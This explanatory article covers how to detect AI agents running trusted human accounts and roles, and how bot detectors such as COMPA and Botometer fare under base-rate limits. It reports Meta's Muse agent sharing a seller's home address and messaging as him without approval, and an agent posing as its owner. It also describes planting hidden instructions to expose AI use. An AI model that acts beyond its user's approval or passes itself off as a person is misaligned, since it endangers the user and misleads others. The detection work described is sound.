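# Detecting when trusted accounts, correspondents and staff roles are run by AI agents

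## What it means for an AI agent to take over a human role

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or a mailbox, that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction. It can operate an account or do a job that other people associate with a particular person, and they may never find out. Suppose a manufacturer has bought parts through the same account manager at a supplier for eight years. Its buyers accept her word on delivery dates and rarely ask for a second quote. Then an agent starts reading and answering her email. Her address and signature stay the same and the tone is close enough, so the buyers still give the messages the trust she earned when she wrote them herself.

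The account manager is the role holder, the person others believe is acting. The operator is whoever or whatever produces the messages, and here the operator has changed. The practical problem is how the manufacturer or the supplier's own security staff could notice the change.

### Theft, delegation and replacement

When an AI agent writes from an account manager's e-mail account, someone may have stolen the account, she may have handed her correspondence to the agent herself, or her employer may have moved her to other work and had the agent write under her name. The buyers see much the same e-mails in each case.

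The familiar way to take over a role is theft, which security staff call account takeover. Someone uses an account that they obtained without the role holder's consent. The podcast host Dial (2026) described a small instance in which a hacker sent Dial's contacts a malicious Dropbox link from Dial's own Gmail address. A few friends fell for it because Dial often does send Dropbox links. This kind of theft doesn't require an AI agent, since a thief can write the messages by hand or have a model write them.

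Delegation is the role holder's own decision to let an agent act in their name. The same essay gives an example. A man who wanted to appear on the podcast answered Dial's conditions immediately and agreeably, and an exchange of 22 messages followed over two days. Dial sent the first four fully believing that the man was writing back, but the replies came from the man's agent. The agent then settled a recording date, and the man did not turn up.

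A person who delegates a role to an AI agent may know very little about what the agent then does. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse struck a deal, gave out his home address and wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from his account when the buyer arrived. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian, adds that the buyer waited 20 minutes and an hour later received an apology for having "got tied up". The buyer thought throughout that he was talking to Robb, who had not approved any of the messages.

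Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, points out that an employee can connect a personal agent to the company mailbox by pressing "Allow" on a consent screen, and that most Microsoft 365 setups do nothing to stop it. The employee can therefore delegate work to the agent without the IT department knowing.

In a replacement, the employer gives a human role to an AI agent. SaaStr, a company that runs events for software businesses, reports that it went from eight or nine salespeople to 1.2 humans and 20 AI agents. The agents have sent more than 60,000 personalized e-mails. SaaStr advertises all this, but people still get confused. According to TeamDay's *SaaStr Now Runs 20+ AI Agents (More Than Humans)*, guests at its events thank an employee called Amelia for help that came from "Amelia AI". A gaming-media firm in the Chinese province of Shandong also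 replaced an employee, but avoided the confusion by labelling the replacement as AI. People's Daily's *Clones de IA generan debate sobre ética en el trabajo* (2026) reports that the message on the staff's screens introduced its sender as the digital avatar of a former employee.

### Why a valid login settles so little

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's standard, separates identity proofing from authentication. Identity proofing ties an account to a real person, usually once, when the account is opened or the employee is hired. Authentication happens at each login and checks that whoever is logging in has the right password, phone or security key. Both make it harder for a thief to use the account, but a thief who has the password and the phone can still get in.

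When an account holder delegates work to an agent, the agent has no identity check to get past. An account manager who honestly proved her identity eight years ago can log in herself this morning and let the agent work inside her session. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on who may authorize such access, describes agents of this kind as "account-level proxies": they read, compare, fill in forms and draft messages within the user's own account, unlike a search engine, which stays outside it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that agents now commonly impersonate their users by operating a browser, in a way that is opaque to the outside service.

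Replacement leaves even less to check. The employer owns the mailbox and issues the credentials, so there is no break-in to detect, and the buyers never verified anything beyond the address. *AI Identity* (2026) calls valid credentials "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for authentic agency. The paper is referring to credentials that belong to AI agents, but the same point applies to the account manager's password.

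The owner of a stolen account is also more likely to help uncover the takeover. After being hacked, Dial wrote to everyone who had received the bad link. When an account manager delegates her mail to an AI agent, or her employer replaces her with one, the people best placed to report the change are the ones who made it. The manager is unlikely to tell her correspondents, since workers have their own reasons to keep quiet about AI use, and the employer may prefer that customers keep trusting the account as before.

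### Writing help and operation

Many honest people let a model write their e-mails, and that alone does not make the model the operator. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) gives assisted writing as an example of assistance, in which a person keeps control of the process and automates a well-defined part of it. An account manager who decides to grant a discount, has a model phrase the letter, then reads and sends it is still doing her job. An agent has taken over that job if it reads the request, decides on the discount and sends the answer, even if she wrote the template.

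An AI agent can take over a human role to different degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five levels, from an agent that acts only when its user invokes it to one that plans and executes everything while the user has only activity logs and an off switch. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from agents, argues that one scale is too coarse and separates how much of the task the AI performs, how far the person stays involved, and how much the AI directs the activity. For example, an AI can write an entire letter while a person makes all the decisions about it.

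People also move gradually from one arrangement to the other. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an agent on his interviews, public writing and internal communications to help him with drafts. He liked the results so much that he let it talk to his more than 1,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). The agent's style could have stayed the same when it went from drafting for Allaire to answering for him.

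This matters because many detectors look only at text. They estimate whether a model produced the wording, not who made the decision or sent the message. They would flag the account manager's polished letter, but they have almost no text to analyze when an agent answers "Thursday is fine" or fills in an order form. They are also less reliable at identifying AI wording in the mixed texts common in office work. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that detectors do poorly when passages are short, when human and machine writing alternate often, or when a person has edited the machine's sentences. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested commercial detectors on essays from before ChatGPT's release. The share of essays that one detector, GPTZero, wrongly flagged rose tenfold when "mixed" verdicts and less confident ones were both counted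 as AI use.

### Where evidence of a new operator can come from

One way to detect a takeover is to compare how the role is being carried out now with how it was in the past. Eight years of mail show when the account manager writes, how long her sentences are, whom she copies in and how readily she gives way on price. A sudden change in that pattern is a reason to ask whether an agent has taken over, but a weak one on its own, because people also change their habits when they have a child or get a new boss. An imitator can also use the archive to copy her habits, as Allaire's agent shows.

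The way AI agents act can also reveal them, whatever they write. Behavioral biometrics identifies people by how they type, move a mouse or otherwise use a device, and software controlling a browser may do these things too evenly or too fast. Only whoever runs the website or the device can record these signals. The buyers at the manufacturer see little more of a correspondent's behavior than when messages arrive. The timing was enough to make Dial suspicious, but an agent's owner can easily add a delay.

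People who suspect they are dealing with an AI agent can test for it. Dial asked whether AI was involved, and the reply acknowledged that AI was "working behind the scenes" before returning to the calendar. Another agent might have denied it. A hidden-instruction test depends less on the agent's honesty. The tester places text in a document that people do not see but a model reads, so that the model's output reveals its use. Some deliberate test seems necessary because people are poor at recognizing AI agents unaided. *Your customers don't hate AI*, a survey by the messaging software company Twilio, found that 75 percent of consumers believe they can recognize a text-based AI agent and that 90 percent failed when tested.

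The remaining way to identify the operator is through disclosure or technical proof. A company can label its agents, and some laws now require it to. For proof, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends access tokens (the digital passes that a service accepts during a session) that name both the user who gave permission and the agent that is acting. Both methods work only as far as the parties cooperate. In Twilio's survey, 81 percent of brands said that their AI agents identify themselves, while 22 percent of consumers agreed.

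### How often an alarm is right

If one of these methods raises an alarm about the account manager, the probability that an agent really runs her account depends on three quantities. The base rate $b$ is the share of accounts in the population that are agent-run. The detection rate $d$ is the share of agent-run accounts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate $f$ is the share of human-run accounts that it flags. The security team wants to know the precision, which is the share of flagged accounts that are agent-run.

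Out of all accounts, a share $bd$ are agent-run and flagged, and a share $(1-b)f$ are human-run and flagged anyway. The flagged accounts consist of those two groups, so

$$\text{precision}=\frac{bd}{bd+(1-b)f}$$

This is Bayes' rule, $P(\text{agent}\mid\text{flag})=P(\text{flag}\mid\text{agent})\,P(\text{agent})/P(\text{flag})$, with the denominator written out.

A company might have 10,000 accounts, 50 of them run by agents, and a detector that catches 90 percent of those 50 but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

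| | Agent-run | Human-run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | about 100 | about 145 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,850 | about 9,855 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The precision is 45 out of about 145, or 31 percent, so more than two thirds of the people the security team calls in have done nothing wrong. Catching all 50 would raise the precision only to 33 percent, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 47 percent. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this point about software that watches for computer break-ins, and concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems.

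A detector that works very well where AI use is common can be nearly useless where it is rare. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 95 percent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5 percent of human-written ones. If half of all essays are AI-written, 95 percent of the essays it flags are AI-written, but if only 1 percent are, that share falls to about 16 percent. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar results for software that spots AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector scored 0.879 on AUROC, a measure of how well a detector ranks real cases above innocent ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With attacks in 2 percent of cases and the alarm threshold aimed at catching 80 percent of them, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

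All three inputs are hard to get. The false positive rate depends on who wrote the human text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* describes a test in which one detector flagged nearly 98 percent of English-test essays by Chinese students as AI-generated, while the detectors rarely misjudged native speakers. A company can measure its own false positive rate on mail written before anyone had an agent, much as the admissions study did with old essays. That study could not estimate the detection rate, because nobody knew which recent applicants had used AI. The base rate is often the most disputed of the three, as it was in the long argument over how many Twitter accounts were bots.

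The example so far assumed a single check, but a monitoring system checks every day, so its errors add up. Even if the false positive rate is far lower, at 1 in 10,000 per person per day, a system monitoring 10,000 staff will raise an average of one false alarm each working day, or 250 in a year of 250 working days. If agents run 50 of the accounts and the system finds all of them during the year, about five in six of the people it flags will have been flagged wrongly.

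Acting on every alarm therefore takes a lot of resources, and ignoring them all makes the system pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. The simplest version is to wait for a second alarm about the same person. If false alarms are random, only about 3 of the 10,000 staff would get two in a year by chance, whereas an account that an agent runs daily should keep triggering the detector.

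The weak assumption is that detectors make errors "at random". Two different detectors can make nearly unrelated errors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two detectors on 1.77 million English pages where any flag had to be a mistake. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, compared with 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. But a single detector that monitors the same person every day can keep repeating an error. For example, a typing monitor may mistake an employee for a machine because she dictates her e-mails after a wrist injury, and it will make the same mistake the next day for the same reason.

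## Social media accounts whose posting habits change

Twitter was an early testing ground for the idea that a change in habits reveals a new operator. In 2011, the new operators were hackers, who stole ordinary people's accounts and sent scams to their followers. *COMPA* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2013) describes a system for finding these stolen accounts. Older tools looked for fake accounts, which behave oddly from the day they are opened. A stolen account has a history of normal posts, so COMPA compares each account's behavior with its own past. The social network also needs a response other than deleting the account, which would punish the victim.

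### How COMPA scores a message

COMPA starts by downloading an account's past messages. For each one it records the hour, the application that sent it, the language, the websites it links to, the users it mentions and its topic, which on Twitter means its hashtags. A seventh feature, the share of messages that stay within the user's local network, was available only on Facebook. The profile is a tally of how often each value has occurred. COMPA skips accounts with fewer than ten messages because that is too few to show the range of a person's normal behavior.

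Every message has an hour, an application and a language. For these features, a value the account has never used gets an anomaly score of 1. A value that appears at least as often as the average for that feature scores 0, and a rarer one scores 1 minus its share of past messages. Egele and colleagues give the example of a user with 12 messages in English and 9 in German. The average is 10.5 messages per language, so a new message in English scores 0 and one in German scores $1-9/21$, or about 0.57. A message in Russian scores 1 because the user has never posted in that language.

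Links, mentions and hashtags need a different rule because many messages have none. A link to a website that the account has linked to before scores 0. A link to a new website scores the share of the account's past messages that contained no link. For example, it scores 0.9 if 90 percent of those messages had no link, and 0 if they all had one.

COMPA then adds up the scores, giving each feature a weight:

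$$3.3\,s_{\text{app}}+1.4\,s_{\text{mentions}}+0.96\,s_{\text{links}}+0.88\,s_{\text{hour}}+0.58\,s_{\text{language}}+0.39\,s_{\text{topic}}$$

The weights come from 5,236 tweets that the researchers labelled by hand, only 94 of which were malicious. A message counts as violating the account's profile if its weighted total exceeds a threshold. The sending application accounts for 44 percent of the total weight, which matters a great deal for AI agents.

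### Why one strange message was not enough

To measure how often legitimate users depart from their usual posting habits, Egele and colleagues took the latest tweet from each of 64,368 randomly chosen accounts. About 4 percent of the tweets didn't fit the account's profile. The researchers set aside those from well-known applications, inspected the other 2,191 by hand and found no sign of a hijacking. Users can depart from their profiles simply by trying a new app or staying up late and posting at an unusual hour.

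In *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015), an extended version of the work, Egele, Stringhini and colleagues call this 4 percent rate "exceedingly high" for practical use. They were collecting about 15 million tweets a day, a tenth of Twitter's public traffic, which at that rate would produce 600,000 alarms a day.

Their solution relies on the fact that spammers usually send much the same message from many accounts. COMPA collects the messages from a given hour and groups those that share four consecutive words or a similar link. It then checks how many messages in each group violate their senders' profiles. For a group of $n$ messages, the share must exceed

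$$\max(0.1,\;0.82-0.005n)$$

At least eight messages in a group of ten must be violations, but 33 are enough in a group of 100, because so many people rarely post the same words by chance. When a group reaches its threshold, COMPA flags every account in it.

Fitness apps such as Nike+ post near-identical messages in their users' names, and these messages violate the profile of anyone who has just installed the app. Egele and colleagues therefore added a rule to COMPA that exempts such apps once they are popular. A fitness app that posts with its user's permission is a primitive form of delegation, so they were treating delegation as noise to filter out.

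COMPA ran on more than 1.4 billion tweets from May to August 2011. When it grouped tweets by shared wording, it flagged 343,229 accounts. After checking samples by hand, the researchers counted 12,382 of the flagged accounts, or 3.6 percent, as mistakes, which implies a precision of about 96 percent.

A check three months later supports the high precision. By then, 76 percent of the messages that had led to a flag were gone, compared with 18 percent of a sample from groups that COMPA considered harmless. Most of the flagged accounts still existed, as one would expect if their owners had regained control and deleted the messages.

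The detection rate is much less certain, since nobody had a list of stolen accounts. The closest thing to a test used 79 tweets whose links appeared on security blacklists. The researchers judged that 41 of them came from stolen accounts, and COMPA's method would have caught 40. The live run missed all of them because Twitter's limit on data requests left time to check only the larger groups. The "roughly 4% false negatives" in the 2015 paper seems to be the 4 percent from the random sample, which were false alarms, not missed hijackings.

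### One account and one patient operator

COMPA in this form cannot detect a hijacker who posts a single message from a single account, as Egele and colleagues acknowledge. It would also miss an AI agent that takes over one person's correspondence. The agent's messages may violate her profile every day, but no other account is sending similar ones, so COMPA has no group to flag.

The 2015 paper tested COMPA without the groups on accounts with very steady habits. Egele and colleagues built profiles for 78 company and news accounts and checked the latest 100 tweets from each. COMPA found no violations for 28 of them, including the Associated Press. At the other extreme, it would have flagged 47 of the Guardian's 100 tweets, probably because several people with different habits post there. A shared customer-service mailbox might show similarly mixed habits.

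This version caught four real hacks of well-known accounts. In April 2013, for example, hackers used the Associated Press account to announce an explosion at the White House, and the US stock market briefly fell by about 1 percent. The tweet's hour and language were normal for the account, but it came from Twitter's website, while the agency's staff normally used an application called SocialFlow, and it lacked their usual link. Comparing writing styles, a method discussed more often for e-mail, might also have caught an error in capitalization. The researchers had set the alarm threshold so that COMPA would catch these four hacks, which makes the result weak evidence of how well it detects hacks in general.

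In July 2013 the restaurant chain Chipotle posted twelve strange tweets and let people believe that someone had broken into its account. Three days later it admitted that it had staged the hack. The detection system COMPA had raised no alarm, because the staff had used their normal software and the tweets were unusual only in mentioning no other users. COMPA was right, since nobody had broken in, but the result is worrying for anyone looking for AI agents. An agent that works in the owner's browser or through the company's usual posting tool leaves the posting software unchanged, and that is the feature COMPA weights most heavily.

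Even an agent that posts through its own app eventually matches the account's profile, because COMPA built most profiles from an account's latest 400 tweets. Suppose a woman who has always posted from her phone hands her account to an agent that posts ten times a day through a new app. At first the app's anomaly score is at or near 1. After 20 days the agent has written half of the 400 tweets, so its app is as common as the average and the score drops to 0. After 40 days the profile contains none of her own tweets.

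Language models have made it easier to imitate an account's posting habits. A model with access to the account can read its history and write a matching message in seconds. Egele and colleagues had thought attackers would struggle to do this for many victims, because they would have to collect each person's history and tailor a message to it.

An AI agent may post like its owner without being instructed to. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, matched 10,659 agents on a social network to their owners' Twitter accounts and compared them on 43 measures of topic, values, emotion and style. The agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled random users, even when the owners had not written them a public description. The study used at most ten recent tweets per owner and did not test whether anyone could tell agent and owner apart. But it suggests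 that an account's posting habits will change less when its owner delegates it to an agent than when a stranger steals it.

### Moltbook and the gaps between posts

The network in that study was Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Only agents were supposed to post there, so the problem was finding the humans, the reverse of COMPA's. Posts about machine consciousness and a religion based on crustaceans made international news, but owners could tell their agents what to post, and a security hole let people post as any agent.

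Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two kinds of activity by timing. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent on a schedule, in this case every four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts one does so whenever the mood strikes. Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap:

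$$\text{CV}=\frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Dividing by the average makes busy and slow accounts comparable. Li classified accounts with a value below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as mixed. For example, two hypothetical accounts might each post five times in 16 hours.

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 08:00, 12:00, 16:12, 20:00, 00:00 | 08:00, 08:30, 09:00, 10:00, 00:00 |
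| Gaps in hours | 4.0, 4.2, 3.8, 4.0 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.0, 14.0 |
| Average gap | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.14 | 5.78 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.04 | 1.44 |

By Li's cut-offs, A is an agent on its own and B has a person behind it.

Li's data covered 226,938 posts from 55,932 accounts over 14 days, but 82 percent of the accounts had posted fewer than five times, which was too few to classify them. Li classified 15.3 percent of the remaining 9,838 accounts as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced and 29.9 percent as mixed. Li traced six viral themes, including a crustacean religion, and found that none of them began with a clearly autonomous account.

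Nobody knew which posts people had prompted, so Li tested the method mainly by looking at what happened after a shutdown. The security hole forced Moltbook offline on January 31, and when it returned on February 3 every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, although the times given in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li takes this as evidence that accounts with irregular timing had people behind them, who noticed the restart and came back first.

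This evidence is weaker than it looks. Every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, so a quick return shows that the owner was paying attention, not that the owner was dictating the posts. Li's 36.9 percent is also hard to reconcile with the 54.8 percent reported elsewhere. Another passage in the paper gives the opposite order, with the scheduled agents resuming before the human operators.

The shutdown may also have distorted the measure. Any account that posted both before and after it has one very long gap in its record. Li describes discarding gaps of less than a second but mentions no correction for this one. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with ten such gaps and a single one of 44 hours, has a coefficient of variation of 1.5, which would classify it as human-influenced. It would need 77 regular gaps to bring the coefficient below 1.0, more than could fit in the 14 days.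 Accounts that returned soon after the restart would often look irregular for this reason alone. In the three-day period after the restart, which the long gap could not affect, the share of autonomous accounts was 47.9 percent.

Li also looked for promotional language, phrases that report a finished task and exaggerated talk of being an AI, and separately checked the owners' Twitter accounts, including whether they had any followers. Neither check was significantly associated with how regularly an account posted (Cramér's V was 0.04 for both, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Li interprets this to mean that each signal captures a separate aspect of human influence. That is possible, but the result would be the same if one or more of the signals did not measure human influence at all. A further analysis found more spam among irregular accounts, though an automated spammer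 can also post irregularly.

### Why irregular timing is weak evidence of a person

Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, accepts that regular timing is a good sign of automation and can be conclusive, since no person is likely to post on the half-hour, day and night, for a week. However, Lewis argues that irregular timing is only some evidence that a person is posting. An agent can post off schedule because another user mentions it, because the site makes it wait and retry, or because its owner closes the laptop. It can also run on schedule and post nothing.

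Regular timing can be much stronger evidence that an account is run by an agent than irregular timing is that it is run by a person. Suppose, hypothetically, that agents run half of all accounts, and that half of agents but only 1 percent of people post at regular intervals. Then 98 percent of the accounts with regular timing are run by agents, but so are 34 percent of those with irregular timing.

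One such agent on Moltbook, eudaemon_0, wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, and nearly a fifth of them followed the previous one by less than a second. In one case, comments of 704 and 763 characters arrived less than a thousandth of a second apart. Nobody types that fast, but bursts like these, with longer pauses between them, still produce a high coefficient of variation in the time between comments.

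*Form Without Function* (2026) interprets irregular timing in the opposite way to Li. It examined the 100 most active Moltbook agents that were still posting and found that 99 had irregular timing, which it treats as strong evidence of automation because the typical gaps were under four minutes. The two studies measure slightly different things, since *Form Without Function* counts comments as well as posts and Li left comments out. But the disagreement shows that the coefficient of variation is little use for detecting automation without the length of the gaps.

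Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, also used bursts of posting as a sign of automation. They studied 303 job advertisements on RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can hire people. Among advertisements that arrived through software connections, 42 percent of consecutive pairs were posted less than a minute apart, compared with 17 percent of pairs posted through the website. The site labeled the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 advertisements, including every one that arrived through a software connection, so the label did not help identify automation.

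Regular timing shows that a schedule controls the posting, but a person may have written everything in the queue, as when a shop schedules a week of announcements on Monday morning. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), which uses Li's measure to study online markets, treats regular timing only as "automation-consistent behavior".

### Comparing an account with its own past

Posting times on Moltbook were hard to interpret partly because every account was new, so Li had to compare each one with a general idea of how agents and people behave. Tools such as Botometer, which scores Twitter accounts by their resemblance to known bots, rely on a similar comparison. An account's own long history is a better standard. If a woman has posted in bursts over breakfast for ten years and her posts start to arrive every four hours, including at 4 a.m., that is unusual for her even if other people post that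 way.

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) uses changes in behavior to look for accounts that do not match any known kind of abuse. Its examples include an account that becomes very active after a long silence and one that switches from personal news to links to other websites. Neither is suspicious at a single point in time, since many honest accounts post often or share many links.

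An account's posting history can also expose a takeover that affects only that account. When hackers used the Fox News politics account in July 2011 to announce that President Obama had been assassinated, COMPA found too few similar messages to form a group. Egele and colleagues then had it compare the tweets with a profile of the account's past tweets, and every feature except the language differed from the profile. They also found that false alarms became less likely as a profile included more past tweets.

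To detect an agent that changes an account's posting habits gradually, investigators need an old record as well as a recent one. A profile that always uses the latest 400 posts will slowly come to reflect the new operator's habits, but one saved two years ago will not. People's own habits also change over two years, so the saved profile will produce more false alarms. Comparing each month's posts with it can still show roughly when the habits changed. Investigators can then check whether the owner bought a new phone around that time, a colleague began sharing the account, or someone connected an agent to it.

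## Counting bots on Twitter

An alarm about one account is hard to interpret without the base rate. Researchers tried for years to measure the share of Twitter accounts that were automated, and by 2022 competing estimates ranged from under 5 percent to a third. They were counting bots, meaning accounts that software controls wholly or partly, and most of those were much simpler than an AI agent. But anyone counting agent-run accounts will face the same problems with thresholds, error rates and definitions.

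### How Botometer scores an account

Many of the estimates came from Botometer, a free tool that Indiana University launched in 2014. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) describes how it worked. Botometer downloaded an account's latest 200 tweets and up to 100 tweets that mentioned the account. It used these to compute 1,150 features covering the user's profile, friends, retweet network, timing, wording and sentiment. It then compared these features with those of accounts that people had already labelled as bots or humans.

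The comparison used a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the account's features, such as whether it has many followers, and then classifies the account as "bot" or "human". The score is the share of trees that classify it as "bot". A score of 0.7 means that 70 percent of the trees did so, not that the account has a 70 percent chance of being a bot. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024) report in *Social Bots* that users very often read the score as that probability. Later versions showed it on a scale from 0 to 5 to discourage this.

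The first labelled examples were 15,000 bots that researchers had caught with honeypots (decoy accounts that attract spammers) and 16,000 human accounts. Varol and colleagues added 3,000 newer accounts, which they labelled with four volunteers by looking at the profiles. Two people who judged the same account agreed only 75 percent of the time.

### Where 9 to 15 percent came from

To turn scores into a count, someone has to choose a threshold and call every account above it a bot. Varol and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on their labelled accounts. They then scored about 14 million accounts that tweeted in English and had posted at least 90 times in three months. Botometer flagged 9 percent of these accounts when trained only on the honeypot bots, and up to 15 percent when trained only on the newer, hand-labelled accounts.

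The estimate varied from 9 to 15 percent depending on the training data. This range is not a margin of error, and Varol and colleagues describe no correction for accounts that Botometer misjudged.

In published results on labelled data, Botometer flagged 15 percent of the human accounts and missed 11 percent of the bots. At those rates, it would flag 15 percent of accounts in a population with no bots. If 100 of every 1,000 accounts were bots, it would flag 89 of them and 135 of the 900 human accounts. The apparent share of bots would be 22.4 percent, and only about two in five flags would be correct.

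An observed share can be corrected if the error rates are known. Let $q$ be the share of accounts that the detector flags, with $b$, $d$ and $f$ as before for the base rate, detection rate and false positive rate. This share is the denominator of the precision formula, $q=bd+(1-b)f$, and solving for the base rate gives

$$b=\frac{q-f}{d-f}$$

In the example, $(0.224-0.15)/(0.89-0.15)$ gives back the true 10 percent.

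If we apply the formula to the 2017 estimate, the upper figure of 15 percent becomes zero and the lower figure of 9 percent becomes minus 8 percent. A negative share is impossible, so the published error rates can't be right for the 14 million accounts. The likely reason is that Varol and colleagues drew 300 of their 3,000 accounts from each tenth of the score range, while most accounts on Twitter had low scores. Their sample therefore had a much larger share of people who looked like bots than Twitter did, which would push up the false positive rate.

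The table assumes that Botometer flags 15 percent of accounts and catches 89 percent of bots. These numbers don't show that Twitter had no bots, but the true share depends heavily on the false positive rate, which the study didn't measure for Twitter as a whole.

| False positive rate | Corrected share of bots |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.9% |
| 5% | 11.9% |
| 10% | 6.3% |
| 15% | 0% |

Varol and colleagues also estimated that, for the real mix of scores, the honeypot version agreed with the human labels for 86 percent of accounts. If 10 percent of accounts are bots, a detector that calls every account human does better, because it is right 90 percent of the time.

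### Choosing the threshold

Later studies used Botometer with thresholds ranging from 0.25 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to *Tu crois que c'est vrai* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019) lowered its threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.3, partly because a new version of Botometer had recalibrated the scores, and classified 21.1 percent of accounts as bots.

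Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, argue that this method is circular. The best threshold depends on how common bots are, because the rarer they are, the stronger the evidence a researcher should require before calling an account a bot. But the study is supposed to find out how common bots are, so researchers who expect many bots will tend to choose a threshold that labels many accounts as bots.

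Even a strict threshold for labelling accounts as bots can produce an inaccurate count. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts, including politicians and openly labelled bots, and reweighted the results to represent a population with 15 percent bots. At a threshold of 0.76, Botometer caught only 20 percent of the bots, and 41 percent of the accounts it flagged were human. These figures imply that it would flag about 5 percent of all accounts as bots, a third of the true share.

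Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also collected scores daily for three months. In their main set of labelled bots, 27 percent of the accounts scored above the 0.76 threshold on some days and below it on others.

### Looking at the flagged accounts

Gallwitz and Kreil checked whether the accounts that Botometer flagged were bots. An earlier study had reported that 9.9 percent of the followers of German political parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the study in May 2019 with the same threshold, the share was 51.8 percent, or 270,572 accounts. They sorted these accounts by score, took every 2,500th and examined the tweets, timing and posting software of the resulting 109.

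None of the 109 accounts was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and Botometer gave almost any account with a single tweet a score near the maximum. Others had not tweeted for months or years, or had once let a mobile game post their results.

Gallwitz and Kreil also examined 121 accounts from a list of 197,971 supposed bots, which researchers had shared after a study of vaccine tweets. Of the 121, 116 showed no sign of automation, and many belonged to doctors and scientists. The other five might count as harmless bots, such as a feed of job openings. Gallwitz and Kreil were looking for "social bots", automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion, and found none in either sample.

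This is strong evidence that most of the flags were wrong, but weaker evidence that there were no bots. Even with none found among 109 accounts, up to about 3 percent of the flagged accounts could be bots, which would be more than 7,000 party followers. The vaccine sample originally had 132 accounts, but 11 disappeared before anyone could inspect them. Since Twitter removes bots, the missing accounts were probably more likely to be bots than the rest. Gallwitz and Kreil also didn't inspect accounts that Botometer had judged human, so they couldn't tell how many bots it missed.

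Human inspection makes mistakes too. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) describes an experiment in which social media users recognized 91 percent of older bots but only 24 percent of newer ones. Gallwitz and Kreil investigated accounts much more thoroughly than those users did, tracing many owners through photographs and professional websites. But proof that a doctor exists doesn't establish who writes the doctor's tweets, which is harder to determine when AI agents can work in real people's accounts.

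### How Botometer's creators responded

Botometer's developers may have corrected some embarrassing mistakes one group at a time. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer flagged 47 percent of members of Congress on Twitter as bots in April 2018, but only 0.4 percent in May 2019, possibly because the developers had added those accounts to the training data. That month it still flagged 12 percent of Nobel laureates and 36 percent of the staff of the German news agency dpa.

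Botometer's developers suggested that some of the German politicians in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test might have automated part of their posting. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser rechecked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged and found only one who had, by forwarding her Facebook posts to Twitter.

In response to other criticisms, version 3 of Botometer added a score that uses Bayes' rule to allow for bots being less common than people. The developers assumed a base rate of 15 percent, the top of the uncertain range they had estimated with an early version in 2017. Kai-Cheng Yang, one of the developers, said in an interview quoted in Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour* that he was not sure the old estimate was still accurate.

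Version 4 uses a separate classifier for each type of bot, which helps it classify unfamiliar accounts. Its training data includes the accounts from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's study, and they accept that it performs better than the version they tested. Yang and colleagues now advise researchers to compare the scores of whole groups, or to repeat an analysis at several thresholds. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) repeats its analysis at 16 thresholds from 2.5 to 4 on the five-point scale. For the highest accuracy, Yang and colleagues recommend labelling accounts from the population under study and training a new detector on them.

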